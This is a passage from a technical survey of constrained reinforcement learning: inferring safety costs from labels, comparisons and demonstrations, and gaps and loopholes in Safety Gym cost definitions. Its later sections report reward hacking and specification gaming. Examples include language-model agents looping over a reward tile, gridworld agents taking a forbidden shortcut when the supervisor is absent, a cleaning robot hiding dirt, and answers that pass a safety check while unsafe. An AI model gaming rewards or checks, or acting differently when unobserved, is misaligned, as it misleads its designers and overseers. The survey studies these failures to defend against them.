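| Hopper | 0 | Whole episode | 1,705 / 0.2% | 1,409 / 0.3% | 83% |
| Walker2d | 0 | Whole episode | 2,947 / 0.2% | 2,783 / 0.1% | 94% |
| Point Goal | 40 | One step | 26.2 / 34 | 24.7 / 35 | 94% |
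| Car Goal | 40 | One step | 27.4 / 42 | 24.3 / 41 | 89% |
| Point Push | 35 | One step | 6.0 / 26 | 2.7 / 31 | 45% |
| Car Push | 35 | One step | 3.1 / 21 | 1.5 / 28 | 50% |

On Goal and Push, the evaluator labelled every step because the robot touches the small obstacles only briefly. These four results therefore don't test credit assignment. RLSF earned only about half of the oracle's return on Push, so something other than late feedback must explain the gap. The comparison itself may explain part of it, because it sets the oracle's best run against RLSF's average over six runs.

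The learned cost overestimated the true cost most on Car Circle. Chirra and colleagues found that adding an allowance to the budget there improved performance, and that larger allowances helped more. But the right allowance depends on the size of the overestimate, which nobody can know without the true cost, and too large an allowance removes the safety guarantee.

They also reused costs learned with the Point robot to train the four-legged Doggo. On Goal, Doggo had a return of 1.20 with the transferred cost and 1.45 with the true one, at similar costs per episode. The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, since Doggo could barely do the task with either cost.

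### Accepting or rejecting an episode so far

RLSF still has to be given a cost budget, but the method in *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) does not. An evaluator accepts or rejects an episode based on its steps so far, and a rejected episode stays rejected whatever the robot does next.

A recurrent network reads the episode and assigns each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is still acceptable, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of costs:

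$$\hat P(\text{acceptable})=\prod_t p_t,\qquad \tilde c_t=-\log p_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big]\le -\log q$$

Suppose four steps have factors of 1, 0.98, 0.5 and 1. The predicted probability is 0.49, and the costs are 0, 0.02, 0.69 and 0, so almost all the cost comes from the third step. The designer chooses $q$, the share of episodes that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues set $q$ to 0.9, which gives a budget of about 0.105 on the learned cost. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy under this constraint. The policy also receives the network's running summary of the episode, so it can react to what has already happened.

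The learned cost looks quite different from the benchmark's indicator. It tends to peak around the step where the true total passes 25, because only the 26th unsafe step changes the evaluator's verdict. An evaluator would reject an episode with 30 unsafe steps just as it would one with 300. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned cost as a substitute for the hidden cost, not a recovery of it.

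They tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with eight runs each, again with simulated labels. The script rejected an episode once the sum of its costs, each zero or one, passed 25. TraCeS's average cost stayed within the budget on all 12 tasks, while that of PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true cost, exceeded it on five.

TraCeS's better record may come partly from its stricter safety rule, so it does not show that an agent learns more from the labels than from the true cost. PPO-Lagrangian had to keep the average cost at 25, whereas TraCeS aimed to have 90 per cent of episodes accepted. A policy whose episodes cost 10 and 40 equally often averages exactly 25, yet the evaluator would reject half of them.

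Two agents can also both pass while performing very differently. On HalfCheetah, TraCeS and the oracle both passed, but TraCeS had a cost of 22.4 against the oracle's 2.1 and earned 21 per cent less reward.

Most of these experiments also used far more feedback than one label per episode. On eight of the tasks, the script gave a label every 20 steps, so a 1,000-step episode supplied 50 labels. In an appendix, Low and colleagues used a single label at the end of each episode, with 5,000 labelled episodes per run. Each cell below gives return, then cost, and the cost budget is 25. AntRun and CarRun come from another suite, Bullet Safety Gym, where the robot runs along an avenue between safety boundaries.

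| Task | Oracle | TraCeS, repeated labels | TraCeS, one label per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 2,519 / 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 1,530 / 50.8 |
| AntRun | 684 / 25.4 | 591 / 21.4 | 518 / 26.6 |
| CarRun | 578 / 22.0 | 568 / 23.3 | 511 / 6.2 |

With one label per episode, return fell on all four tasks and cost exceeded the budget on two. On HalfCheetah, the agent earned half the oracle's return at twice the permitted cost, even though it had about 5,000 labelled episodes, against 2,700 in the main experiment. Costs varied widely between the HalfCheetah runs, with a standard deviation of 52, so some runs probably stayed within budget. Still, these results are the closest to the inspector's problem at the start of the section, and they are much less reassuring than the headline results.

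Wrong labels hurt some tasks more than others. With 1,000 labelled episodes and 20 per cent of labels wrong, the average cost on Hopper rose from 18 to 49, while on Ant it hardly changed.

### Comparing pairs of episodes

People often find it easier to say which of two episodes was safer than to judge one alone. Li and colleagues use such comparisons in PbCRL, together with a safe or unsafe label for each episode. Their starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of an episode, the model gives the probability that an evaluator prefers the first episode as

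$$\Pr(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point. PbCRL treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly on the limit, whose learned cost is 0. Safe episodes should therefore have negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs, and the budget on the learned cost is simply 0.

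This model can rank every episode correctly and give each cost the right sign, yet still get the average wrong. Suppose the limit is 25 and five episodes have true costs of 0, 10, 15, 20 and 155. They average 40, so the policy fails. Learned costs of −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 2 have the right order and signs, but they average −0.6, so the policy appears to pass. Li and colleagues argue that averages like this are common in safe reinforcement learning because one accident often leads to more, which produces a few very costly episodes.

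Their remedy, the dead zone, pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes above a margin $\delta$ instead of just above zero. In the example, raising the last episode's learned cost from 2 to 6 would bring the average to 0.2 and reveal the violation. Another term in the training objective spreads the learned costs apart to give the policy a clearer signal.

PbCRL first trains the cost network on 18,000 queries about recorded episodes, then uses 2,000 more during policy training. In that second stage it adjusts $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy throughout. The two competing methods were PPO-BT, which uses the plain Bradley–Terry model, and RLSF. These are the results on the four tasks whose full figures have not come up already, with return followed by true cost:

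| Task | Budget | Oracle | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,247 / 4.9 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |

PbCRL achieved 87 to 90 per cent of the oracle's return on the velocity tasks and nearly all of it on Goal. Its average cost stayed within the budget on all four tasks, while PPO-BT exceeded the budget on three.

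The Button task supports the explanation about averages, because it shows that a cost network can be good at telling safe episodes from unsafe ones and still give the policy a wrong estimate of the average cost. PPO-BT's network classified 82 per cent of episodes correctly, slightly more than PbCRL's 80 per cent. Its policy met the learned budget, with an average learned cost of −0.5, but the true cost was 51, above the limit of 40.

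How well the remedy works depends on the initial margin. On Goal, with a budget of 20, the true cost was 28.1 with no margin, 27.5 with a margin of 0.1, 18.5 with the chosen margin of 1, and 16.5 with a margin of 2. Comparing those settings required the true cost, which a designer in this situation doesn't have.

The recorded episodes also helped somewhat. They came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which in this study trains on the true cost, so the data probably included many episodes near the real limit. A designer who had such an agent would not need to infer the constraint. TraCeS also started from recorded data, but when Low and colleagues repeated four tasks without it, the agents stayed within budget on all four, with somewhat lower returns.

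### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an older approach that uses no verdicts, the agent watches an expert who obeys some unknown rule and infers the rule from rewards that the expert passes up. If the shortest route to a goal crosses a bridge and the expert always takes a longer route, the bridge is probably forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry formalised this idea in 2020 for small problems with a known model of the environment, adding one forbidden action at a time. A version for continuous robot control followed from Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network $\zeta$ gives each step a value near 1 if it seems permitted and near 0 if it seems forbidden. The agent trains on the known reward with a cost of $1-\zeta$, then compares its own behaviour with the expert's. The network's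 parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big]$$

This raises $\zeta$ where the expert goes and lowers it where only the agent goes. An extra term discourages unnecessary prohibitions. The cycle then repeats. The method deals with absolute prohibitions, so the designer sets the budget close to zero.

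In the robot experiments, HalfCheetah and Ant could earn reward most easily by moving backwards, but the hidden rule barred them from going more than 3 units in that direction. The new method and a baseline adapted from GAIL, an established method for imitating demonstrations, both matched the expert.

The two methods produced different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned with Ant to a Point robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Agents trained on the new method's constraint again matched the expert. Agents trained on the baseline's constraint committed no violations but earned less reward than agents that ignored the rule, probably because the baseline's constraint was too restrictive. The scores on the original task had shown no sign of this.

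Li and colleagues cite two successors by Xu and Liu, one from 2023 that estimates how uncertain the inferred constraint is and one from 2024 that makes the inference more robust to errors in the model of the environment. Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because it needs detailed expert demonstrations, which can be expensive or impossible to collect where safety matters most.

### Who still has to choose a budget

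| Method | Feedback | Does the designer supply a cost budget? |
|---|---|---|
| RCI | The step at which a monitor stopped the episode | Yes |
| RLSF | Safe or unsafe segments | Yes |
| TraCeS | Episodes accepted or rejected so far | No, but the designer sets the share to be accepted |
| PbCRL | Comparisons, plus safe or unsafe episodes | No |
| Inverse constrained RL | Expert demonstrations | Yes, close to zero |

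With TraCeS and PbCRL, the agent doesn't need to be told the budget, but whoever labels the episodes must still apply one. In the experiments, a script added up the unsafe steps and compared the total with a fixed number. A person watching a video could hardly distinguish an episode with 25 unsafe steps from one with 26. Human evaluators would apply a vaguer standard of their own, and their labels would hide the arbitrary choice of budget.

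Low and colleagues ran one small test with a human evaluator, who rejected HalfCheetah episodes in which the robot fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled episodes per run, agents trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 test episodes, compared with 15 for RLSF and 10 for a simpler baseline. With so few episodes, the gap between TraCeS and RLSF could be chance. The researchers also switched off the task reward, so the test couldn't measure how much return the agent gives up for safety.

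### Would the trade-off survive a different notion of harm?

In nearly all the robot results above, a script derived the labels from the benchmark's own cost. A method that comes close to the oracle can therefore rebuild a useful version of that cost from weaker feedback. This is an achievement, but it doesn't test whether the cost itself is well designed.

In the earlier example, one policy grazes the edges of hazards for 25 steps and the other drives straight through a hazard for 25 steps. The script would label both acceptable under TraCeS and would rank neither above the other in a comparison for PbCRL. No amount of this feedback could teach an agent that one is worse. A human evaluator might well reject the second policy, and the return that an agent can earn within the rules might then be quite different.

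Researchers could repeat the experiments with labels based on the simulator's depth readings, though some methods could use these labels more readily than others. PbCRL's learned costs can take any value, so comparisons based on depth could shape them. TraCeS accepts any rule under which a rejected episode stays rejected. RLSF's cost is always 0 or 1, so it could learn that deep intrusions are forbidden and shallow ones are not, but not that a deep intrusion is five times worse than a shallow one. Chirra and colleagues chose binary costs because people find it easier to classify a state as safe or unsafe than to grade it.

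PbCRL has been tested once on human judgements of harm. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Another language model judged PbCRL's answers better on harmlessness 82 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for Safe RLHF, an established method. The experiment had no true cost and therefore no oracle. It suggests the method can work with human preferences, but it can't show how much return a robot would lose under a human standard of safety.

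The gap to the oracle is an unreliable measure even by the benchmark's own standards, because an agent that knows the true cost may still train badly. In Low and colleagues' Hopper results, PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost had a return of 1,046 and a cost of 29, which was over budget. TraCeS had a return of 1,611 and a cost of 17. The labels TraCeS learns from contain strictly less information than the true cost, so the difference must come from training, the stricter rule or luck.

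The form of the feedback can also change how the inference methods rank. In its original paper, with a label for every step, RLSF earned 94 per cent of the oracle's return on Goal with the Point robot. In Li and colleagues' experiments it earned 25 per cent on Goal and came last, which they attribute to labels that covered whole episodes. Their budget was also tighter, at 20 instead of 40, but the oracle's return was only about 10 per cent lower, so the budget alone is unlikely to explain the drop. On Walker2d, RLSF had the lowest return of any method in Li and colleagues' study but the highest in Low and colleagues' study, where it received a label every 20 steps, used about 15,000 labelled episodes and incurred almost no cost.

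The papers on RCI, RLSF, TraCeS and PbCRL don't address how the standard algorithms would rank under late costs. Each trains a single Lagrangian algorithm on its inferred cost. Low and colleagues also ran CUP and FOCOPS, but only with the true cost. RCI's result suggests that timing matters a good deal, because the same algorithm had far fewer violations when the same total cost arrived earlier.

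Late costs might hurt CPO more than PPO-Lagrangian. The episode totals would still show when either algorithm was over budget. But CPO then uses whole updates to reduce cost, and a poor critic would give it little information about which actions to change, while PPO-Lagrangian would keep learning from the reward. To test this, researchers could train both on Safety Gym's usual tasks, once with the normal cost and once with each episode's total cost moved to its last step. The budget and the set of safe policies would stay the same, so a reversal in the ranking would come from the timing of the cost alone.

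## Gaps and loopholes in cost definitions

The experiments with late and inferred costs mostly used the benchmark's own cost as the true measure of harm. But a policy can keep that cost low and still do damage. The cost may leave out a kind of harm, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding it. It may also assign a harmful behaviour a lower cost than a safer one, which gives the agent a reason to choose the harmful one. Ray and colleagues mention both faults in describing the case against hand-written safety rules. Using up the budget is not a fault of this kind, because the designer decided in advance to accept that much cost.

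### Harm that the cost leaves out

The clearest examples are the vase in level 1 of Goal and the pillar in level 1 of Push, which the robot can hit without incurring a cost. An agent trained for reward still has a reason to steer around the pillar, because it is rigid and driving into it wastes time. The vase is light enough to push aside. The robot's lidar detects it, but Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists the vase's constraint as "nothing", so the agent has no safety incentive to avoid it.

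This is a documented design choice, but it limits what a score means, because an agent with zero cost at level 1 may have hit the vase in every episode. It could also affect transfer. Ray and colleagues suggest training an agent at level 1 and moving it to level 2 to see how quickly it adapts to new safety requirements. An agent trained at level 1 of Goal would already have learned to ignore vase readings.

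Even where vases carry a cost, the default cost ignores where they end up. A robot that pushes a vase across the arena in 20 steps has the same cost as one that jostles it on the spot for 20 steps. Turning on the optional displacement cost while keeping the one-or-zero rule would cause a worse problem, because according to *engine.py*, this cost applies at every step and ignores only displacements below a millimetre. If the robot nudged a vase at step 100 and drove off, each of the remaining 900 steps would cost 1. Since a step can't cost more than 1 in total, hazards and other vases would add no cost for the rest of the episode.

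The hazard cost also has gaps, because it depends on the distance from the hazard's centre to a single point on the robot. Doggo can stand with a foot in a hazard without incurring a cost if that point is outside. In Push, the box can slide through a hazard without adding to the cost. Whether either counts as harm depends on what the hazard represents. Sliding the box through it would be a problem if it represents wet paint, but not if it represents ground that is dangerous only to the robot.

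A designer could close each of these gaps individually, but would have to think of it first. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that should move a box without breaking a vase, scratching the furniture or bumping into people. They argue that listing every such constraint is laborious and brittle. As an alternative, they discuss a general penalty for any difference between the environment and how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This could protect the vase even if nobody had listed it. But the designer still has to choose how to measure the difference, and the penalty may discourage the robot from doing its task at all.

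### Behaviour that the cost rewards by accident

The incentives below follow from how the benchmarks define cost. They are not reports of what trained agents do.

A robot that crosses a hazard of radius $R$ at $v$ metres per step incurs a cost of about $2R/v$, so doubling its speed halves the cost, as in the earlier crossing example. Going faster also lets the robot reach more goals, so a fast crossing leads to both a higher return and a lower cost than a slow one.

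Whether a fast crossing beats a detour depends on how long the detour is. Suppose the robot earns $g$ units of return per metre of useful travel, and going round the hazard adds $e$ metres. Under a Lagrangian penalty $\lambda$, driving through is worth it if

$$\lambda\,\frac{2R}{v}<g\,e,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \lambda<\frac{g\,e\,v}{2R}$$

The largest penalty $\lambda$ at which crossing a hazard yields a higher return than going round it therefore doubles when the speed doubles. On a 2-metre trip with a hazard of radius 0.2 metres halfway, the shortest detour adds only about 0.04 metres. The reward for the trip is about 3, or 1.5 per metre. At 0.016 metres per step, crossing yields more only if $\lambda$ is below 0.0024, and at twice that speed only if it is below 0.0048. Both thresholds are tiny, so an agent that can steer well should go round in either case. The incentive to speed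 through is stronger when several hazards block the way and make the detour long. If the detour adds half a metre, the two thresholds rise to 0.03 and 0.06.

Speed makes it harder to avoid objects, so a constrained agent might learn to slow down. Researchers could test this by comparing agents' speed inside hazards with their speed elsewhere.

Pillars create a similar incentive. A robot that rams a pillar and bounces off after one step has a cost of 1, while a robot that leans gently against it for ten steps has a cost of 10. The vase cost partly avoids this problem, because a vase hit hard keeps moving after the robot has gone, and each step of movement adds 1 to the cost.

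**Simultaneous contact.** Because the aggregate cost can't exceed 1, a second violation during a step that is already unsafe is free:

$$c_t=\max\big(c_t^{\text{hazard}},\;c_t^{\text{vase}},\;c_t^{\text{gremlin}},\dots\big)$$

A robot that spends 12 steps in a hazard and then 12 steps pushing a vase has a cost of 24. If it does both during the same 12 steps, the cost is 12, so it could do this twice in an episode under a budget of 25.

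The layout limits how often this can happen. When the simulator places objects, it keeps a default radius of 0.4 metres around each hazard and 0.15 metres around each vase, so vases start outside the hazards. A vase would mostly overlap a hazard only after the robot had pushed it there. The robot is more likely to hit two vases at once, because their centres can be 0.3 metres apart, which leaves a gap of about 0.1 metres between them. It would then incur the cost of hitting only one.

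Adding up the costs instead of taking their maximum would count a hazard and a vase separately when both incur a cost at the same time. It wouldn't necessarily count two vases separately, because the simulator also reduces the signal for each kind of object to 0 or 1. Counting every contact would require the raw costs.

An agent can stay within a cost budget by ending the episode early. In velocity tasks that allow this, such as HopperVelocity, an agent that speeds the whole time and falls over at step 20 has a cost of at most 20, which is within a budget of 25. The agent also loses the return from the remaining steps, so it has a reason to fall over only if the penalty for continuing outweighs the reward.

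*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides evidence that agents can learn this kind of behaviour from a penalty in the reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models to play text versions of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. On an island where each step loses 1 point and entering the water ends the episode, the smaller models learned to head for the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because a short episode lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search.

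### Using up the budget

OpenAI's announcement of its benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), explains the budget with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer sets the fine, whereas in constrained reinforcement learning the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. A car that collides at exactly the permitted rate has therefore done what its designer asked, so if that rate is too high, the mistake is in the budget.

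Likewise, an agent that finishes with a cost of 24.9 against a budget of 25 is using its allowance as intended.

The way an agent uses the allowance can still exploit the definition of cost. Safety-Gymnasium sets the speed limit in its velocity tasks at half the maximum speed of a trained agent. Take that maximum as 1 unit of distance per step and suppose the body can change speed instantly. An agent that never breaks the limit covers 500 units in 1,000 steps. With a budget of 25 it can speed on 25 steps, and the benefit depends on how fast it goes:

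| Speed on the 25 speeding steps | Cost | Distance covered | Gain over never speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent over the limit | 25 | 500.125 | 0.025% |
| 50 per cent over | 25 | 506.25 | 1.25% |
| Twice the limit | 25 | 512.5 | 2.5% |

All three policies have the same cost, but the most extreme speeding gains a hundred times as much distance as the mildest. A designer who accepted 25 steps of speeding might have had the mildest kind in mind. If the cost were proportional to the excess speed, extreme speeding would gain no more distance per unit of cost than mild speeding. Real bodies take time to accelerate, so the actual gain would be smaller than in the table.

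### Have agents learned to exploit these costs?

No published study appears to document an agent in Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium exploiting the standard cost in any of these ways. Ray and colleagues don't report one. They did expect that physics errors in the simulator could affect the reward, since a comment in the code describes a cap on the reward as a last resort against such errors.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the costs are sound, because the usual experiment couldn't reveal a loophole. It trains and scores agents on the same aggregate cost, so an agent that discovered fast crossings would appear better, with a higher return and a lower cost. To expose the behaviour, an experiment needs a second measure of harm that is not used in training.

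AutoCost came closest to such a test in Safety Gym, because it trained agents on other costs and then scored them on the original one. Agents trained on the variant with refunds kept entering hazards, so this replacement cost failed to protect against the original harm. These agents may have learned to collect refunds, or they may have ignored a cost that gave them little reason to avoid hazards.

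*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes the general problem in language models under the name "safety hacking". It considers a system that generates several answers and picks one with a high reward from those that a learned safety check accepts. Safety hacking occurs when the chosen answer passes the check but is unsafe, not counting cases where the system declines to answer. The risk depends partly on how often unsafe answers pass and partly on how high their best rewards are. If the unsafe answers that pass also tend to have the highest rewards, choosing by reward will favour them. A robot trained for return under a flawed cost is similarly drawn towards places where the reward is high and the cost misses the harm.

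### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) found a loophole in a small experiment and then repaired it. The environment is a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can move, vacuum up dirt, drop it in the bin, or cover it with a rug. It can carry one load at a time, and an episode lasts 40 steps.

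The robot's reward comes from a sensor that counts how many cells don't look dirty. The true objective, which the robot never sees, is the number of loads delivered to the bin. The robot can cheat by covering the dirt or by picking up a load and never delivering it, since either way the cell stops looking dirty.

Before training anything, Osei checked the gap with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt it stood on and made no deliveries, and its sensor score was 24.0 out of 24. The other delivered the dirt instead, averaging 3.6 deliveries, and its sensor score was almost the same, at 23.9.

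Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, on the sensor reward alone. To stop the cheating, a second agent had an added cost:

$$c_t=\mathbf 1[\text{the robot covers dirt}]+\mathbf 1[\text{the episode ends with the robot still carrying dirt}]$$

Its training reward was the change in sensor score minus twice this cost. Both agents also received small extra rewards for moving towards dirt or the bin, which in theory don't change the best policy. The results below come from one final episode for each agent.

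| | Sensor reward only | With the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Honest demonstrations | None | 20 episodes, supplying half of each training batch |
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Increase in sensor score | 2 | 3 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Loads delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The second agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four loads. Osei concludes that the added cost eliminated both kinds of cheating, but the results support this only for covering dirt. The agent still had a cost of 1 without covering anything, so it must have ended the episode carrying a load. This could be an exploit, or the agent may just have run out of time.

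Discounting gives the agent a reason to keep the load. Picking up dirt raises the sensor score by 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 comes only at the end of the episode. Osei used a discount factor of 0.95, so a penalty $n$ steps away has a present value of

$$2\times 0.95^{\,n}$$

which falls below 1 once $n$ reaches 14. Leaving the hints aside, picking up a load at least 14 steps before the end and never delivering it is therefore better than leaving it on the floor. Delivering it is better still, because the robot avoids the penalty and can collect another load. But an agent that hasn't learned to reach the bin would still profit from holding on to the dirt. The network's input also doesn't include the time, so the agent can't tell when the penalty is close.

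The figures for the first agent are also inconsistent. The grid starts with a sensor score of 20, so an increase of 2 should give 22, not 23. If 23 is right, the agent also picked up a load and kept it, which would support Osei's statement that it discovered both exploits. If the increase of 2 is right, the agent used only covering in its final episode.

The cost may not account for all of the improvement, because the second agent also had more training and honest demonstrations. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the first agent after new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in its memory, so the demonstrations evidently mattered a great deal. Training an agent with demonstrations and no cost would show how much the cost contributed.

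The strongest part of the study is a simple proof. Every patch that stops looking dirty ends up covered, delivered or still in the robot's possession, so over an episode

$$\text{increase in sensor score}=\text{loads delivered}+\text{total cost}$$

The cost therefore exactly measures the gap between the increase in the sensor score and the actual deliveries. If a designer could enforce a hard limit of $K$ on the cost, deliveries could never fall more than $K$ below that increase. An idle robot would also satisfy this guarantee, because its sensor score increase and its deliveries would both be zero.

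Osei reports no new exploits, and the proof shows that none were possible because the cost covers every dishonest way to raise the score in this grid. This coverage was possible because Osei built the gap deliberately and knew exactly what the cost had to prevent. The designer of a navigation task with moving objects and simulated physics has no comparable list of exploits to prevent. The study also offers only indirect evidence about loopholes in costs, because its loophole was in the reward and the cost was added to fix it.

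### Scores that the agent never sees

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built their gridworlds around the same separation between a visible reward and a hidden measure of success. The agent trains on the reward, and researchers then evaluate it with a performance function that reflects what they actually want. One of the tasks, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, has a box blocking the short route to the goal. Pushing it down leaves it stuck in a corner, while pushing it sideways takes longer but allows the robot to move it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this task, gives the scores:

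| Route | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

The reward alone puts the harmful route ahead by 2 points. The hidden score puts it behind by 8.

Other tasks contain more obvious loopholes. In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. It can earn as much reward by moving back and forth over one arrow as by sailing round the track, but the hidden score measures progress round the track. In the tomato garden, the reward depends on how many plants look watered, and the agent can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head.

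Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each task. On the box, boat and tomato tasks, both earned high rewards and did poorly on the hidden score. The same happened on a task where a supervisor is present only half the time, because both algorithms learned to take a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

Çağatan and Zhao found that training can create a gap between visible reward and hidden score. Before training, their small language models did badly on both in the boat race. After training, a model with 7 billion parameters had a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero, because it had learned to move back and forth over one arrow. An unclear task may explain part of this gap, since the prompts never mentioned laps. When the researchers told a larger, untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose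 from −9 to 22, still well below the maximum of about 50.

A good hidden score can also be misleading, because it measures what an agent does and not its reasons. In another of the gridworlds, an agent should not interfere with a tile that may switch it off. One language model had an excellent hidden score there, but its written reasoning showed that it behaved safely because it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

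However, the gridworlds don't test loopholes in a cost function, because the island, their only task with a written safety constraint, has no separate hidden score. The constraint is to stay out of the water, but both algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested ignored it and entered the water more than 100 times.

Researchers could add a hidden score to Safety Gym without training new agents. They could take agents already trained on level 1 of Goal, turn on the vase cost only during testing, and compare how often constrained and unconstrained agents hit the vase per goal reached. If the constrained agents hit it more often, avoiding hazards would have shifted some of the harm onto an object that their training cost ignores. The same test runs could record how far vases move, how fast robots cross hazards, and how many objects they touch at once.

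Leike and colleagues anticipate the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent on a score it never saw. They reply that designers want agents to follow the spirit of an objective, because any written objective may contain mistakes. In a benchmark like Safety Gym, the hidden score would help evaluate the cost definition as well as the agents. If every agent met the budget but broke the vase, the cost definition would be at fault. The score would also reveal a useful difference between algorithms if some caused much less hidden harm than others at the same written cost and a similar return.

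A hidden score also stops being useful if researchers train towards it. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent trained by "peeking" at the performance function would not count as progress. Once a benchmark publishes its extra measurements, researchers may tune their methods to them, so somebody would need to withhold a few or change them regularly. People also write the hidden score by hand, so it can miss the same harms as the cost.

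### Do constraints only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues discuss the main objection to their own approach. A designer who might write a bad reward function might also write a bad cost function, so constraints may just move the difficulty of specifying the right behaviour from the reward to the cost.

They reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn goals from people, because the techniques for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes safety rules easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for hitting a person is relevant to both.

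Constraints need not depend on hand-written costs, but a learned cost can also have gaps, which is the kind of failure seen in safety hacking. If the people who label episodes never see a vase break, or don't notice it, the learned cost will probably omit it too.

Transfer experiments with inferred costs give mixed support to the conjecture about reuse. RLSF's learned costs transferred from Point to Doggo, but one constraint inferred from demonstrations was apparently too restrictive on new robots. Even Safety Gym's hand-written cost for Goal changes between level 1 and level 2.

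With constraints, the designer in OpenAI's car example no longer has to guess the right fine for a collision, but still has to define what counts as one. If the definition ignores scraped doors, a car can scrape any number of them and stay within the permitted collision rate, however well the algorithm adjusts the fine.

Even if the cost is perfect, the reward can still be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward. Osei's first agent could have done all its cheating without touching a hazard. The paper's method deals with uncertain rewards but assumes that any safety constraints are correct, so it would need to be combined with a method that checks the cost.

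The objection is therefore right that designers can still specify constraints incorrectly. Separating costs from rewards may still make mistakes easier to find, because a reviewer can check a short list of forbidden events without knowing the rewards. A reviewer who compared the level 1 cost for Goal with a list of the objects in the arena would immediately notice that the cost omits the vase. Noticing that the cost favours fast crossings takes more work, because the problem appears only in how the cost adds up over time.
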